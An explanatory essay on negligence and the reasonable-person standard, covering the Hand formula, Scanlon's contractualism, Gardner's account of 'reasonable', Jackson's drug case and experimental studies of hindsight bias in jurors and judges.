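In *The Disaggregated Hand Formula*, Atiq gives the example of a company that can spend $1,001 to remove a 10 per cent chance of $10,000 in damage to the property of a town's only resident. The expected loss is $1,000, one dollar less than the precaution costs, so the formula lets the company leave the risk in place. Yet the company has a hundred shareholders, and the precaution would cost each of them only $10.01. Jotwell's *Does the Hand Formula Express Efficiency or Justice or Both*, a review of Atiq's article,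 describes the critics' general complaint that when the burden is only slightly greater than the expected harm, the person who creates the risk owes nothing, even if someone else is very seriously injured.

### What the economists can say

William Landes and Posner reply to the complaint about jury instructions that Hand was making explicit what courts had long been doing. On their view, judges can weigh costs against risks without writing out the formula. This is plausible for the radio case, but less convincing as a claim about what "negligence" means to jurors, who have never heard of the formula.

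Missing numbers are often not a serious problem, because in many cases one side clearly outweighs the other. Nobody needed statistics to see that a cheap radio was worth having on a tug that towed barges through March gales. Manufacturers sometimes have figures. Atiq describes a case from the 2000s in which Maria Calles sued Scripto, a maker of cigarette lighters. She argued that childproofing the lighters would have cost $50 million and prevented $200–270 million in damage, and the Illinois Supreme Court held that a jury could infer negligence. Even if the true cost were double her estimate and the damage prevented were half, the two would be about equal.

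Economists also care about how the rule affects people's behaviour. If the owner in the crowded harbour has to pay damages whenever he goes without a bargee, he will hire one, because the $10 wage is less than the expected $50 in damages. If courts also made him pay for going without the second bargee, he might spend $10 to prevent $4 of harm, which would raise freight charges.

The fairness objection is harder to answer. In *Fairness Versus Welfare* (2002), Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell hold that legal rules should be evaluated only by their effects on people's welfare. Their position is strongest when the risks are mutual. Barge owners in the same harbour endanger one another about equally, so a rule that made each of them spend more on care than that care saved them would leave them all poorer, including the ones it was supposed to protect.

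They could say something similar about the lone resident. Atiq suggests that a shareholder who did not know whether he would turn out to be the resident would want the company to take the precaution. But if he had an equal chance of being any of the 101 people, his average loss would be $9.90 without the precaution and $9.91 with it, so only a dislike of large losses would make him pay the extra cent. Most people have that dislike, which is why they buy insurance, and an economist can include it in L. Including it would not make the risk mutual, though, because the resident knows he isn't a shareholder and will not get a share of the savings.

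Atiq proposes a compromise. A court should first compare the largest burden on any one person with the largest expected loss to any one person. If one is much greater than the other, that counts strongly in favour of the person who stands to lose more. The court should add up all the burdens and expected losses only if the two are close. The idea draws on several philosophers, including T. M. Scanlon, who judges conduct by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Under this test, the resident gets his precaution, since his expected loss of $1,000 is far more than the largest individual burden of $10.01.

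But if the company had a million shareholders, the same comparison would require it to spend about $10 million to spare one man an expected loss of $1,000. Atiq acknowledges that totals also matter, and suggests that courts might tolerate bigger gaps between individuals when the total cost of safety is much higher than the total benefit. That is sensible, but someone would then have to decide how big a gap to tolerate.

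### Running the test on a real case

To apply the formula to the *Anna C*, a system would need a list of the precautions open to her owner and the cost of each. It would need harbour records showing how often barges broke loose at different hours, in different weather and with different amounts of traffic. It would also need records of how often a bargee had saved a damaged barge, to estimate what difference his presence makes. It would have to use only figures that the owner could have obtained before the accident. It should also check its estimates against what other barge owners did.

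P is a factual matter, but estimating it still takes judgement. The chance that a barge breaks loose will look small if the system counts every barge in New York, and much larger if it counts only those in busy slips on windy afternoons in wartime. Wages and repair bills are factual too, but the other entries on both sides depend on what people value. B includes the bargee's freedom to go ashore and, in the cricket case, the pleasure of the game. Keating mentions a toy figure with a spinning blade, where a court has to weigh how much children enjoy a realistic toy against the injuries it may do to other children. L includes those injuries, and there is no market price for harm such as the loss of a child's eye.

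Someone also has to decide whether small savings to many people can outweigh a serious injury to one, and whether some risks are too great for cost to matter. A system that reported only that B was less than P × L would hide these choices from the parties. It should state the values it used and show whether doubling or halving them would change the verdict.

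## Scanlon's transmitter room: what others could not reasonably reject

People can be good at getting what they want and still be unreasonable. In *The Rational Versus the Reasonable*, the philosopher Sibley (1953) asked whether unreasonable conduct has to be irrational. He imagined two people with equally strong claims to a sum of money, such as the commission on a sale. Suppose they are Ruth and Tom, and the $1,000 reaches Ruth first. She keeps it all, knowing that Tom can't afford to sue and that they will never work together again. If money is all she cares about, this is rational because it serves her ends. It is also unreasonable, because she cannot offer Tom any terms for sharing the money that he could be expected to accept.

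The American political philosopher John Rawls took up this distinction in *Political Liberalism*, calling the reasonable and the rational "two distinct and independent" ideas (Young 2005, *The (Un)Reasonableness of Rawlsian Rationality*). For Rawls, reasonable people are willing to propose fair terms of cooperation and to keep to them if others do. He thought the two ideas were independent because nobody can work out what is fair just by thinking harder about their own interests. Keating relied on the same contrast when he objected to the economists' reading of the Hand formula.

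In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the Harvard philosopher T. M. Scanlon built a theory of right and wrong around the question of which terms other people could accept.

### Scanlon's test

Scanlon, whose theory is usually called contractualism, holds that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that "no one could reasonably reject" as a basis for informed, unforced, general agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* gives the full definition and explains how to apply it.

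Tom may let Ruth keep the money because he is tired of arguing, but that does not make her conduct right. Whether it is right depends on whether he has good grounds to object. Ruth also has to defend a general principle, such as "whoever receives a shared payment may keep it." The grounds for objecting must be ones that people in the same position generally have, so neither can rely on an odd personal preference.

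Rawls imagined people agreeing on how to organise a society without knowing who they would be in it. In Scanlon's version, everyone knows their own position, and they consider other people's interests because they want to be able to justify themselves to those people.

Whether my objection to a principle is reasonable depends on how it compares with other people's objections to the alternatives. If the principle is hard on me, but every alternative would be harder on somebody else, I can't reasonably reject it.

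### Jones and the viewers

Scanlon's best-known example concerns Jones, who is trapped in a television station's transmitter room. Equipment has fallen on his arm and crushed his hand, and it keeps giving him agonising electric shocks. To free him, his rescuers would have to turn off the transmitter for fifteen minutes. A World Cup match with a large audience is on, and it won't finish for an hour. Jones's injury will not get worse if they wait.

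One principle would let the rescuers wait until the match is over. Jones can object that this leaves him in agony for an hour. Another principle would require them to free him now, and each viewer can object to losing fifteen minutes of football. Jones has a much stronger objection than any single viewer, so the rescuers should turn off the transmitter.

A utilitarian, who judges actions by the total welfare they produce, would add up the viewers' losses. If the hour of shocks is a million times as bad for Jones as the interruption is for one viewer, they would rescue him when half a million people are watching, but not when two million are. On Scanlon's view the size of the audience makes no difference, because we compare Jones's loss only with that of one viewer at a time.

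Scanlon compares objections one by one because he thinks morality is a matter of justifying oneself to each person. Even with two million viewers, each loses only fifteen minutes of football. A viewer would be making an absurd demand if she told Jones to put up with the shocks so that she could see the second half, and the demand would be no less absurd if her neighbour made it too. Rawls had complained that utilitarians ignore "the separateness of persons" by treating gains to some people as making up for losses to others.

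In *Philosophers and the World Cup*, a blog post written during the tournament, Bertram (2006) joked that some Harvard philosophers might rescue Jones at once, but that the case fails as an appeal to common moral convictions. A more serious objection is that people can agree with Scanlon about Jones without accepting his theory. Rule consequentialists, who favour the rules that would have the best results overall, can also support a rule that requires an immediate rescue.

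The philosopher Derek Parfit offered a different explanation of such cases. Suppose Blue faces 100 days of pain and many other people face 10 days each, and a doctor can treat either Blue or all the others. Most people would treat Blue, as Scanlon's method requires. Now suppose that everyone faces 100 days, and the doctor can either spare Blue all of hers or spare everyone, including Blue, 10 days. Blue would get 90 fewer days of relief under the second option, while each of the others would get only 10 fewer under the first. If we compare people one by one, the doctor should still treat only Blue, even if that leaves a million others with ten million more days of pain in total. Parfit thought this conclusion was clearly false.

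He concluded that Blue has the stronger claim in the first case because she is worse off than the others, and that people should be allowed to combine their objections. This handles both of his cases well. It also means that a large enough audience might outweigh Jones, unless being so much worse off than the viewers gives his objection enough extra weight.

### Is the test circular?

Critics have often said that Scanlon's test is circular. Jones could reject the principle of waiting on the ground that it is wrong to leave a man in agony for the sake of a football match. But he can use that ground only if he already knows that it is wrong, and then he doesn't need the test.

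Scanlon's defenders reply that "it is wrong" is not a permissible ground for rejecting a principle. People have to point to what the principle would do to them, and wrongness is decided only after everyone's objections have been compared. Ridge (2001) makes this reply in *Saving Scanlon*, arguing that the grounds must be agent-relative, meaning that they refer to the person objecting. Jones can complain that *he* will be in pain, but not that the world will contain more pain or more wrongdoing.

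This works well for Jones, whose pain is bad for him whatever anyone thinks about morality, but less well for Tom. If Ruth keeps the whole $1,000, Tom gets $500 less than he would from an equal split, but splitting it equally would leave Ruth with $500 less. If money is worth the same to both, their losses are equal, so comparing them does not show that Ruth should share.

Tom's objection has to be about how he is treated, and Scanlon allows objections of that kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a lawn that can stand being walked on by a tenth of the population, and a principle that reserves it for a privileged racial minority. Other people can reject that principle, even if the only alternative is to keep everyone off the grass, because the principle treats race as a reason for giving some people more. Tom can likewise say that receiving the money first gave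 Ruth no better claim to it.

But to accept either complaint, we must already think that race, or getting to the money first, is a bad reason for giving someone more. Scanlon's test therefore requires prior judgements about what counts as a good reason, and people who disagree about those can apply it correctly and reach different verdicts. The test isn't strictly circular, since nobody has to know the final verdict before using it.

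### Would it forbid every risky activity?

Jones is already in pain when his rescuers decide what to do, but most decisions about safety affect people who will each probably be unharmed, even though someone will be harmed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Bob, who lives in a large city and is killed by a car while walking his dog, through no fault of the driver. Bob had benefited from driving all his life, but not enough to make up for an early death. His objection to a principle that permits driving seems stronger than anyone's objection to doing without a car. If so, driving is wrong, and so is any other useful activity that will eventually kill someone.

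Fried (2012) presses this objection in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* She argues that many of the principles contractualists propose are disguised forms of aggregation, and that the rest work only for a few odd cases. Applied to ordinary conduct that carries some risk, they "would rule out all action".

The usual reply is to change when people make their objections. Suppose, as an invented example, that a vaccination programme covers a million children. Without the vaccine, one child in a hundred will go permanently deaf. The vaccine prevents this, but it will kill about one of the million children, and nobody can tell which.

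On the *ex post* view (Latin for "from afterwards"), the child who dies has a stronger objection than any one of the ten thousand who would otherwise have gone deaf, because death is worse than deafness. The programme is therefore wrong on this view. On the *ex ante* view ("from before"), each child's objection depends on that child's prospects when the decision is made. Every child trades a one-in-a-hundred chance of deafness for a one-in-a-million chance of death. That is a good trade for each of them, so none can reasonably reject the programme.

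Both views are compatible with judging people only by what they could know. The officials know beforehand that about one child will die, so taking that death into account does not require hindsight. The views differ on whether the objection should have the full weight of a death or the much smaller weight of a one-in-a-million chance of death.

Scanlon took the ex post view in 1998 but has since moved away from it, and the encyclopedia cites his *Reply to Zofia Stemplowska* (2013) for the change. Most contractualists now accept the ex ante view or a mixture of the ex ante and ex post views. Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015) defends the ex ante view as a way "to count the numbers without aggregating".

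One worry is that this makes contractualists into utilitarians. When a million children have identical prospects, the programme that is best for each of them also produces the greatest expected total, so the two theories give the same answer. They give different answers when some people bear the risk and others get the benefit. In an example that goes back to the philosopher Elizabeth Ashford, Jeb is an Amish farmer who wants nothing to do with modern life but lives under a flight path. Debris from an aeroplane falls on him and kills him. Unlike the vaccinated children, he had nothing to gain from the risk, so he could have objected to it even beforehand.

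Still, if Jeb's chance of dying this way was one in ten million, a traveller who could never again visit her parents overseas might have a stronger objection than he does, even though he has nothing to gain. The encyclopedia suggests another answer, which is to consider principles for risky activities in general. Jeb benefits from living among people who are free to pursue their own aims, even when this puts others at a small risk. He may do the same when he takes a horse and buggy onto a public road.

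Jeb's case also shows that Fried's first charge does not hold for every version of the theory. If the flights gave him a one-in-a-hundred chance of dying and saved each passenger only ten minutes, a utilitarian would let the planes fly given enough passengers, but a contractualist who compared individuals' prospects one by one would stop them however many passengers there were.

The ex ante view has trouble with cases like Jones's. Suppose someone is trapped in the transmitter room during every World Cup final, and each of a hundred million viewers has an equal chance of being that person. Beforehand, nearly all of them might prefer a rule that the match be finished, since each would avoid a certain interruption by accepting a tiny risk of an hour's agony. The rescuers would then be following a rule that everyone had reason to accept, but it would be strange to justify Jones's agony to him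 on that basis.

Many people think it matters whether the victim can be identified at the time. The philosopher Frances Kamm compares two rules for ambulances. One allows them to speed if this saves five patients for every pedestrian it kills. The other forbids a driver to brake for a pedestrian she can see if the delay would kill the five patients inside. The numbers are the same, but many people accept the first rule and reject the second. Some contractualists therefore judge general policies by everyone's prospects but give full weight to the objection of a person who is already in danger. This approach would permit the vaccine and require rescuing Jones.

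Comparing people's prospects one by one gives a worse answer in a case from the philosopher Sophia Reibetanz. A hundred workers are in a field with one unexploded mine, which is certain to injure one of them seriously. Only one other person, Z, can disarm it, and doing so will certainly give him pneumonia. The injury is ten times as bad as the pneumonia, so if the pneumonia counts as 1, each worker's one-in-a-hundred chance of injury counts as 0.1. Z therefore has the strongest objection and may refuse, even though one worker will then suffer ten times as much as Z would have. On the ex post view, Z has to disarm the mine, because the injured worker's objection counts as 10.

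Neither view gives the answer most people want in every case. The ex ante view is more useful for everyday risks, because without it hardly anything would be allowed. But anyone who relies on it has to explain why someone who is certain to be harmed should count for so much less just because nobody can yet identify them.

### Five lives against one

Ignoring numbers seems right when one man's agony is weighed against other people's enjoyment of a football match, but it seems wrong when the losses are equal. In a case based on an article by the philosopher John Taurek, the tide has trapped five swimmers on one rock and a sixth on another. A lifeguard has time to reach only one rock, and anyone she doesn't reach will drown. Each of the six can object equally strongly to being left. None of the five can add that four others will also die, because each person can object only to what happens to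 them.

If only individual objections count, perhaps the lifeguard should toss a coin to give everyone an even chance. Some contractualists accept this. Others argue that tossing a coin would wrong the extra people on the more crowded rock. A toss would be fair if there were one person on each rock, because their claims would balance. But if the lifeguard still tosses a coin when four more people are on the first rock, she acts as though those four were not there. Any one of them can object to that on their own behalf, so she should save the five.

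This is an ingenious way of reaching the answer most people want, but Michael Otsuka, another philosopher, has criticised it. An extra swimmer's claim decides the matter only because someone else's claim has already cancelled out the claim of the person on the other rock. On her own, the extra swimmer would only have tied with him. The argument therefore still seems to combine the claims of several people, which is the kind of disguised adding up that Fried complains about.

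It also depends on the losses being equal. Parfit imagined a choice between one person suffering agony for a hundred years and a million people suffering it for a hundred years less a day. The one person has a stronger individual objection, but only by a day. Contractualists can say that the objections are close enough to count as equal, and then favor the larger group. But a day of agony is still terrible, so they have to say how large a difference they would ignore. Atiq's proposal for negligence cases, which draws on Scanlon, left a similar question unanswered.

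### Gardner's simpler account

Scanlon's critics and defenders both rely on judgements that go beyond the meaning of "reasonably". John Gardner thought this was to be expected. In *The Mysterious Case of the Reasonable Person* (2001), he writes that "reasonable" in law simply means "justified". A reasonable belief or fear is a justified one, and the reasonable person is someone whose actions, beliefs and feelings are justified wherever they need to be.

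Gardner also holds that a person's action is justified only if there was a reason for it, no conflicting reason defeated that reason, and the person acted for that reason. He acknowledges that the last condition is controversial, and Scanlon would not apply it to whether an act is permissible. Scanlon considers a doctor whose dying patient, in great pain, wants a drug that will relieve the pain but also kill him. If giving the drug is permissible, Scanlon thinks it remains so when the doctor's real motive is to inherit the patient's money, although the motive reflects badly on the doctor. On Gardner's account, that doctor was not justified. Gardner and Scanlon can therefore agree about every reason for and against giving the drug and still disagree about whether this doctor acted reasonably.

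On Gardner's account, we need to specify what is being called reasonable. Someone who helps with a robbery because a gang has threatened him may feel a reasonable fear, but that fear may only excuse his action, not justify it. A reasonable action also need not be the best one. Ruth and Tom could split the commission or agree to toss a coin for it, and either choice might be justified. Gardner says English judges allow for this when they review public authorities' decisions, by asking whether any reasonable authority could have made the decision, even if the judges would have preferred another.

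The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein says that the reasonable person shows appropriate regard for both her own interests and those of others. Gardner doubts this adds much, because it does not say how much regard is appropriate. Jones's rescuers could accept Ripstein's description and still disagree about whether to turn off the transmitter.

Gardner and Macklem, in an essay on reasons and reasoning, also criticise the contrast between the reasonable and the rational that Sibley began with. On Gardner's account, if Tom's claim is a good reason for Ruth to share the money, she has failed to respond to a reason that applied to her, and is rational only in the narrow sense of being good at getting what she wants. That sense is still useful for describing people like Ruth, but she cannot work out from it how much to give Tom.

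Gardner lets common practice settle what is justified in one kind of case, where several rules would work equally well and what matters is that everybody follows the same one. A juror can then treat the local rule as the reasonable one, because people have relied on it. But she first has to decide that the rules are equally good. If the local custom is unjust to some of the people who live under it, it is not justified just because everyone follows it.

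Gardner's account requires a juror to find out what was justified, but it gives her no method. This is a good reason to think he is right about the word "reasonable", though it can seem disappointing. Economists, utilitarians and followers of Scanlon can all call an action reasonable and understand one another, even though they weigh reasons differently. If the word's meaning included one of their methods, the others would be misusing it, and they could settle their disagreement by looking up the definition.

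Anyone who wants a method therefore has to choose one and defend it on other grounds. Scanlon decided that only individuals' objections count and that small ones cannot add up to outweigh a large one. A judge could understand the word "reasonable" and still add up the viewers' disappointment and leave Jones where he was. To show that the judge was wrong, Scanlon would have to argue that other people's enjoyment cannot outweigh a man's agony.

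## The doctor with three drugs: judging by what could be known

Jones's rescuers knew what would happen if they turned off the transmitter and if they waited. Most people have to act knowing less. In 1991, the Australian philosopher Frank Jackson described a doctor, Jill, whose patient John has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint without completely curing it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure John completely and the other will kill him, and Jill cannot tell which is which.

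Almost everyone thinks she should give him drug A, and some invented scores show why. Suppose a complete cure scores 10, partial relief 8 and death −10,000, and, for simplicity, that A is certain to bring partial relief. Jill thinks B and C are equally likely to be the cure, so her expected score for each drug is the average in the last column.

| Drug | Score if B is the cure | Score if C is the cure | Average |
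|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 10 | −10,000 | −4,995 |
| C | −10,000 | 10 | −4,995 |

Drug A has by far the best average outcome, but Jill knows when she prescribes it that one of the other two drugs, though she can't tell which, would cure John and do him more good. So a choice can be reasonable even when the person making it knows that another option would turn out better.

Kiesewetter (2011), in *“Ought” and the Perspective of the Agent*, quotes the case and notes that it is also a counterexample to the rule of doing whatever is most likely to turn out best. Drug A has no chance of being the best, while B and C each have an even chance, so under the rule Jill would risk John's life to cure a rash. With the scores above, B would be worth giving only if the chance that it kills him were below about 1 in 5,000.

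### Facts, evidence and beliefs

Suppose C is in fact the cure. Did Jill do wrong by prescribing A? Derek Parfit held in *On What Matters* that "wrong" has several senses here. *Not Knowing Everything That Matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, includes his definitions.

- An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong, in the ordinary sense, if we knew all the morally relevant facts.
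- It is wrong in the belief-relative sense if it would be wrong if our beliefs about those facts were true.
- It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense if it would be wrong if we believed what the available evidence gives us decisive reasons to believe, and those beliefs were true.

Relative to the facts, Jill should have given C. Relative to her evidence, she was right to give A, because as far as she could tell from it, B and C were equally likely to kill. Her beliefs happened to match her evidence, so giving A was also right relative to her beliefs. But if she had convinced herself because of a dream that B was the cure, giving B would have been right relative to her beliefs and badly wrong relative to her evidence.

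The magazine article has a simpler example. Someone snatches a sweet from a baby for fun, not knowing that it is poisoned, and so saves the baby's life. Taking the sweet was right relative to the facts but wrong relative to the thief's beliefs. Someone else sees a label warning that the sweet is poisonous to infants, fails to draw the obvious conclusion and lets the baby eat it. That person does nothing wrong relative to their beliefs, but they ignore their evidence.

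The law's idea of reasonable conduct is closest to the evidence-relative sense. Menlove's lawyers wanted the court to judge him by his own beliefs about the haystack. Kiesewetter mentions the usual objection to such tests, that people could escape a duty by refusing to believe an inconvenient truth, however strong the evidence for it.

Parfit thought we should use all these senses. The magazine article considers whether we could use only one sense of "wrong" and add what we are taking as given, as in "wrong, given only the evidence available to her". It concludes that "given only" makes no clear sense, because the importance of one fact always depends on others. For example, whether a promise binds someone depends on whether she made it freely. This is a problem for anyone judging an act by a single fact, but less so for a court, which can ask about everything the agent had to go on, including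 what she had good reason to assume.

### Do the facts alone decide?

Objectivism, held by philosophers including G. E. Moore and Judith Jarvis Thomson, is the view that what a person ought to do depends on the facts, whether or not she knows them. Objectivists agree that Jill would be unreasonable, or would deserve blame, if she risked John's life by giving B or C. But they say it doesn't follow that she ought to give A.

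Their best argument is about advice. Suppose a pharmacist who knows that C is the cure tells Jill, "You ought to give him C." That sounds true, and it seems to answer the question Jill was already asking. But if what she ought to do depends on her evidence, which favours A, the pharmacist seems to have said something false. Similarly, when Jill orders a laboratory test, she seems to be trying to find out what she ought to do, but on the evidence view she already knows.

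Kiesewetter thinks we can solve these puzzles by paying attention to time. The pharmacist's advice concerns what Jill ought to do when she treats John, and by then she will have heard it, so her evidence will favour C. This works well when Jill gets the advice, but less well when the pharmacist writes "Jill ought to give C" in a note she never receives, since many people would still call the note correct. Nobody, however, would call Jill careless for not following it.

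Objectivists have trouble explaining how Jill should choose. She knows that A is not the best drug, so if she is an objectivist, she has to conclude that she ought not to give it. A rational person tries to do what she thinks she ought to do, so Kiesewetter argues that Jill would then have to pick B or C, which everyone agrees would be irresponsible.

*Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness* (Graham, 2021) tentatively defends objectivism. Graham had argued earlier that a conscientious person cares about how serious a wrong is as well as about avoiding wrongs. Giving A is certain to be a small wrong, because it leaves John with some of his rash, while giving B or C might be a terrible one. Jill can therefore knowingly do the small wrong to avoid risking the terrible one. This is a good answer, but it means she decides by the odds, as she would on the evidence view. The two sides then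 agree about which drug she should give and when she would deserve blame. They still disagree about the word "ought", but a court can decide whether Jill acted reasonably without settling that disagreement.

### When ignorance is unreasonable

Jackson stipulated that Jill could not tell B from C. Real doctors can often look things up or run a test, and whether they should also depends on their evidence. In the scored example, a test that identified the cure would raise John's result from 8 to 10, a gain of 2 points. Jill should run the test if it meant one more day of itching, which would take off 1 point, but she should give A straight away if it required a painful biopsy, which would take off 5. This also partly resolves the puzzle about research, because Jill can know that A is the right drug to give on her present evidence and still have good reason, on the same evidence, to look for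 more.

Now suppose another doctor prescribes penicillin without opening the patient's file, which records an allergy. Given what she believed, the prescription was reasonable, but she should have known about the allergy. Philosophers call this culpable ignorance. It is not obvious whether she is to blame only for leaving the file closed or also for the prescription. If she is to blame only for leaving the file closed, she did nothing worse than a colleague who was just as lazy with a patient who had no allergies. If she is also to blame for the prescription, she did something worse than her colleague, although the only difference between them was luck.

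Negligence law largely avoids this problem by counting what people should have known as well as what they did know. It treats the doctor as though she had read the file. Kmart's staff did not know about the milk in *Ortega*, but careful staff would have found it. The same idea appears in the Model Penal Code, an influential set of model rules for American criminal law. Under the Code, people who take a substantial and unjustifiable risk are reckless if they were aware of it and negligent if they should have been.

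This doesn't require anyone to investigate everything. The decision to stop looking is also made with limited information and has to be judged on that basis. Opening a file takes a minute and may save a life, so there is no good reason to skip it. If a doctor opened the file and found no allergy listed because a clerk had forgotten to record it, she has done enough unless something else should have made her suspicious.

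Lawyers usually express this idea as foreseeable harm, meaning harm that a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated. The psychologist Kim Kamin and the legal scholar Jeffrey Rachlinski searched California's statutes and found "foreseeable", "foresight" and related words in 193 of them. In the cricket case, the club knew that balls sometimes reached the road, but Lord Porter held that foreseeability is not always enough for liability.

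Whether a harm was foreseeable also depends on how we describe it. Almost anyone who builds beside a river can foresee that it might flood one day, but hardly anyone can foresee that a barge will break loose on a particular night in March and jam under a particular bridge. Courts have to choose a description somewhere in between, because otherwise they would find nearly every harm foreseeable or almost none. They also have to choose it when they already know exactly what happened.

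### Can people set aside what they know?

American courts expressly forbid hindsight when they judge a police officer's use of force, but the ban is useful only if people can obey it. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested whether people can ignore hindsight in a negligence case. They played 76 Stanford undergraduates a half-hour recording, with slides, about a new drawbridge in Duluth. Boats did not use the river in winter, but ice or debris could lodge under the bridge and cause a flood. Keeping an operator there all winter to raise the bridge if necessary would cost the city $100,000 a year, and a flood would do $1 million of damage. The participants had to apply the Hand formula, under which the operator was worth hiring only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was more than 10 per cent.

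One group acted as members of a planning committee deciding whether to hire the operator, and 24 per cent (6 out of 25) chose to. A second group heard almost the same evidence as jurors in a trial. They also learned that the city had not hired an operator, that a barge and ice had jammed under the bridge in its first winter, and that the resulting flood had damaged a bakery. The judge told them to consider only what was known when the city made its decision. Even so, 58 per cent (15 out of 26) held the city liable.

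A third group heard the same trial, but the judge also warned them about hindsight and asked them to think of all the ways events might have gone differently. These instructions made no measurable difference, and 56 per cent (14 out of 25) held the city liable.

The study was small, and some of the gap may have come from the difference between a planning meeting, where people try to get a decision right, and a trial, where they look for someone to blame. The jurors also received no instructions about the burden of proof. They did give higher estimates of the risk than the planners, which suggests that hindsight affected their estimates. But jurors who held the city liable gave similar average estimates to planners who wanted to hire the operator (about 18 and 16 per cent). Some participants may have settled on a verdict first and then picked a number to match.

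An accident can be a good reason to raise an estimate of risk. Suppose a city official thinks the yearly chance of a flood is equally likely to be 2 per cent or 14 per cent, so her overall estimate is 8 per cent. She decides not to hire an operator, and a flood comes in the first winter. A flood is seven times as likely if the higher figure is correct, so she should now be seven-eighths confident in that figure and raise her estimate to 12.5 per cent. She should hire an operator for next winter. Going without one last winter was still reasonable, because 8 per cent was the right estimate at the time. A juror who applies 12.5 per cent to the earlier decision is using the correct estimate for next winter, but is judging the city by something it could not have known.

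### What reduces the effect

In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń report ten experiments with 2,043 participants. They preregistered all ten, recording their plans before collecting the data. Their main story is about Ms Russel, a strawberry farmer whose workers live near a river that flooded two years ago. This year she expects no flood and spends the flood-protection money on new kitchens for the workers' houses. In one version, the river stays low. In the other, a downpour "that nobody saw coming" floods the houses, and a worker and his two children die.

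Participants who read the tragic version thought that a flood had been more likely and that Ms Russel had less reason to expect a dry year. They also agreed more strongly that she should have been aware of a substantial risk, which was the researchers' measure of negligence. Statistical analysis suggested that knowing about the flood made people think Ms Russel had more reason to expect it, which made them think her more negligent and so blame her more. The effect on how much punishment they thought she deserved did not depend on their view of what she had reason to expect. About a third of that effect came through judgements of how likely the flood had objectively been and how negligent she was, and the rest seemed to come directly from the deaths.

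The researchers then tried several ways to reduce the effect. Each number in the table is the gap between the average ratings for the two endings, divided by how much individual ratings varied. By convention, 0.5 is a medium-sized effect and 0.8 is a large one.

| What participants saw in the flood story | Negligence | Blame | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ending | 0.61 | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| Both endings side by side, each with its own farmer | Very small | 0.49 | 0.63 |
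| One ending, after estimating the risk without knowing it | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Two possible endings, then which one happened | No clear effect | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| One ending, and an expert's statement that the risk had been 5 per cent | 0.28, no clear effect | 0.38 | 0.63 |

Asking for an estimate in advance helped only a little. When Kneer and Skoczeń combined these results with those from a second story, about a man who speeds through a crossroads, asking for an estimate did not clearly reduce the effect on judgments of negligence or blame, but the alternative ending and the expert both did. The alternative ending's success is surprising, since Kamin and Rachlinski's judge had also told jurors to imagine other outcomes. This is probably because the judge left the imagining to the jurors, whereas Kneer and Skoczeń wrote out the other ending for their participants. Kamin and Rachlinski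 noted that participants in earlier successful experiments had to give reasons why things might have gone differently.

More than half the participants who had just read the expert's figure of 5 per cent still put the risk higher. The experiment found no clear effect on judgments of negligence, but with 169 participants it could have missed a small one. Because an expert's figure can influence jurors so strongly, a wrong one can mislead the whole jury. All the participants were English speakers recruited online in the United States.

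Hindsight can bias professional judges too. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises an experiment by Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan (2016), who gave 84 German judges a criminal case either with or without its outcome. Judges who knew the outcome thought the harm more foreseeable and were more likely to find negligence. The participants had only one to eight years of trial experience, so the result may not apply to more experienced judges. The researchers doubt that careful thought is enough to remove the bias. They think people search for causes that explain what happened and pay little attention to facts that pointed the other way, and that a diligent judge may do more of this.

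In the German study, knowing the outcome made judges think the particular harm had been more foreseeable, but it made no clear difference when they were asked about harm in general. The researchers suggest that the vaguer question may have meant different things to the two groups of judges, since only one group had a particular accident in mind. So a court can't assume that asking a vaguer question would avoid hindsight bias.

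### Is it a mistake to blame unlucky people more?

Suppose Frank and Su drive to work with equal care. A child jumps in front of Frank's car and dies, while Su arrives without incident. It seems natural to blame Frank more, but also unfair, because he could not control what happened. Many philosophers have found such cases puzzling, and Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made the puzzle famous under the name "moral luck".

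Kneer and Skoczeń don't see much of a puzzle. Most people don't blame Frank more when they see the two cases together, as they would if they really believed that outcomes should affect blame. In the side-by-side flood experiment, about four in five participants rated the two farmers as equally negligent, and a clear majority blamed them equally. In the crossroads story, the figures were 90 per cent for negligence and 86 per cent for blame. But only about half the participants thought that the lucky and unlucky people deserved the same punishment. Kneer and Skoczeń conclude that people are mistaken by their own standards when they let the outcome affect their judgements of probability, negligence and blame. They conclude that the outcome really is part of what people mean by deserved punishment, although people probably give it too much weight.

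The argument is strong for probability and negligence but weaker for blame. After seeing both cases, a minority still blamed the unlucky farmer more, and this minority was large enough to leave a medium-sized difference in the averages. The majority's opinion doesn't show that the minority was mistaken. People who see two cases together may also rate them equally to look consistent. Someone who thinks outcomes matter can add that Frank now has duties that Su doesn't, such as facing the child's parents.

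But those duties concern what Frank should do after the accident. They don't show that he drove less carefully than Su. The law already separates how carefully someone acted from what they owe to some extent, since a careless shop owes no damages until somebody is hurt. A court can consider the outcome when deciding compensation, and perhaps punishment, without using it to judge whether the defendant acted reasonably.

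Keeping them apart is harder because hindsight bias isn't the only problem. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* distinguishes it from outcome bias, the tendency to assume that people who cause accidents have been careless. Hindsight bias makes a juror think that Ms Russel should have seen the flood coming, while a juror with outcome bias may accept that she couldn't have seen it and still feel that she must have done something wrong. An expert's figure for the risk directly corrects hindsight bias but may do little about outcome bias. This might be why some extra blame remained in the expert experiment, unless those participants thought that the deaths justified it.

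### What to withhold from a judge

The surest way to stop an outcome from affecting people's judgment is not to tell them about it. David Wexler and Robert Schopp proposed splitting negligence trials so that jurors would decide whether the defendant had been careful before they learned what happened. Kamin and Rachlinski thought this might be the only complete cure, but they saw enormous practical difficulties. Jurors would guess that there had been an accident, since otherwise nobody would have sued. Oeberst and Goeckenjan think that German courts could not do it, partly because only the judge may decide what the judge sees. They suggest keeping the outcome from expert witnesses instead. In a medical case, the expert would receive only the information the doctor had at the time.

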